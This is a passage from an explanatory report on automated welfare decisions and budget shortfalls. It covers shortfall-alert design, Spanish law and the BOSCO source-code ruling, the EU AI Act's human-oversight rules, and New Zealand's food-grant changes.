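Training may help, and an agency can check whether it does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the screen has a button for requesting money. In an experiment, the agency could give officials 100 test files, ten of which call for a request, and count the requests they make.

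Discretion can also lead to different results for two families with the same needs because one has a more persuasive caseworker. Ponce Solé himself counts greater consistency among the advantages of AI. English law limits this problem by requiring an authority that departs from its own policy to have good reasons and give them to the applicant. For budget requests, a more effective safeguard is to report everyone in the same position together, so that the budget holder learns about all 250 eligible people who are unpaid and not just the one with the most persuasive caseworker.

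This would also save time. Reviewing 250 refusals at ten minutes each takes almost 42 hours, and if they all have the same cause, the official will write the same reason 250 times. With one signed decision on the shortfall, officials could spend that time on applicants with unusual circumstances, and it would be clearer who is responsible.

### How to design a shortfall alert

Software can notice a shortage long before the money runs out. Suppose a programme has 12,000,000 for the year and pays each recipient 1,000 a month. It starts with 1,000 recipients in January, and the number grows by 20 a month. At the end of March, the software can calculate:

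projected shortfall = spending so far + expected cost of the remaining months − budget

= 3,060,000 + 10,260,000 − 12,000,000 = 1,320,000

At this rate, the programme cannot pay everybody in full in November. The warning's usefulness depends on how long it takes to get more money. The table is based on assumed times of one month for a reallocation and four months for a supplementary appropriation.

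| Alert at the end of | Money left | Months of full payments left | What can still arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8,940,000 | 7 | Reallocation or supplementary appropriation |
| August | 3,440,000 | 2 | Reallocation only |
| October | 1,100,000 | 0 | Neither |

A program that checks the balance only when it makes a payment gives its first warning in November. A spreadsheet is enough to make the forecast.

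The alert should give a range, because the growth in March may not continue. The shortfall is 870,000 if the programme gains 10 recipients a month from April instead of 20, and 1,770,000 if it gains 30. The forecast should also include eligible people who are waiting. If it counted only approved applicants, South Africa's distress grant would look better funded than it was, because the agency wrongly refused eligible people.

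A forecast sent to a shared inbox is of little use, so the agency should send it to a named person who can move money or ask the legislature for it, and set a deadline for a written reply. That person could find the money, pass the request to someone with more power, or refuse and give reasons. If no reply arrives by the deadline, the agency should send the forecast to the next level. Publishing the forecast and the reply would let applicants see whether they are waiting because of an administrative delay or because somebody decided not to pay for more places.

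The software estimates the shortfall, and a person decides whether to take the money from schools, roads or another benefit. This arrangement is compatible with the reserve of humanity, since Ponce Solé accepts AI as support for a human decision.

An alert cannot make the budget holder act. In October 2025, the US Department of Agriculture warned of the food aid shortage two weeks before it suspended the benefits. Agencies may also exaggerate their forecasts to get a larger budget, and finance officials would start to ignore alerts if many proved false. An auditor could discourage exaggerated forecasts and false alarms by comparing each year's forecasts with what the programme spent.

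### What Spanish law requires

The current rules in Spain, the European Union and New Zealand give people various roles in automated decisions, but none of the rules described here requires anyone to look for more money.

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 defines an automated action as one that a public body carries out entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of an employee. The body must state who is responsible for the result if it is challenged. The article does not exclude discretionary decisions, although Ponce Solé would like it to. Germany allows full automation only where a law permits it and there is no discretion, and Catalonia allows it only for decisions based on objective criteria. Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights of 2021 reserves discretionary decisions for people unless other rules provide for automation with safeguards.

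Vaquer Caballería notes that Spain's social security law does not allow automated decisions on non-contributory pensions, which support people on low incomes who have not paid enough contributions. The law allows automated procedures for other social security benefits. The exclusion keeps a human involved in decisions about some of the poorest claimants, but it does not increase the money available to them.

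Spain's best-known dispute over such software concerns BOSCO, which electricity companies use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on their bill. Errors in the program's setup affected thousands of vulnerable people. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, asked the government for the source code in 2018. The national transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results, but not to the code.

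Two courts upheld the government's refusal to provide the code. They accepted that it was the state's intellectual property, and that attackers could use it to reach connected databases with information on people's taxes, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* overturned these decisions on September 11, 2025, and ordered the government to provide the code. According to Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, the principle is that the state cannot use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

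The court decided the case under Spain's transparency law, so it did not rule on whether a person should have made the decisions. It also had no shortfall to consider, because electricity companies finance the discount, which does not stop when a ministry's budget runs out. The ruling could still help applicants for benefits with a fixed budget, because source code can show that a program rejects people when the balance reaches zero, even if their letters give ineligibility as the reason. But if an official enters the budget or the number of places each month, as in Brazil, outsiders need those figures as well as the code.

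### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, reverse a result and stop the system. Ponce Solé adds that a public body must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This authority covers the system's results, not the budget.

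The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses under the Act include software that ranks applications for income support "in a context of limited resources or processing capacity", and software that distributes limited hours of home care. *Recital 58*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position. The rules recognise that resources may be scarce but treat the amount as fixed, so an official could comply fully with Article 14 by moving one applicant up the ranking and another down.

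Many benefit systems may also fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce a result, whereas a program like Missouri's home care algorithm only adds up points that people have chosen.

The oversight rules do not yet apply to high-risk uses of this kind. They will apply from December 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The National Law Review reports that the original date was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it less than a week before that date.

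### New Zealand's food grants

New Zealand decided in its 2025 budget to give some decisions back to staff. The Ministry of Social Development's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* describes a plan to remove automated decisions from special grants for food and dental care, and from online reapplications for a temporary supplement, with the stated aim of involving staff more. An official who talks to a family about a food grant may notice other problems, but the conversation takes time, and some people may be too embarrassed to ask for food in person.

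The same package extends automation to other decisions, letting software start a review of a benefit, confirm the amount or stop the payments, as long as the decision follows simple rules and involves no discretion. Anyone who challenges an automated decision gets a review by a person. Tahirí Moreno instead wants software to approve benefits freely but not to take them away without a human check.

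The ministry expected the whole package to reduce operating spending by NZ$157.9 million over five years, after small increases in the first two years. It gave no separate figure for food grants, so the total does not show how much the return to human decisions would cost. All eligibility rules stay the same. Staff can take over the decision on a food grant, but the package gives them no new power to ask for more money when a family needs more than the rules allow.
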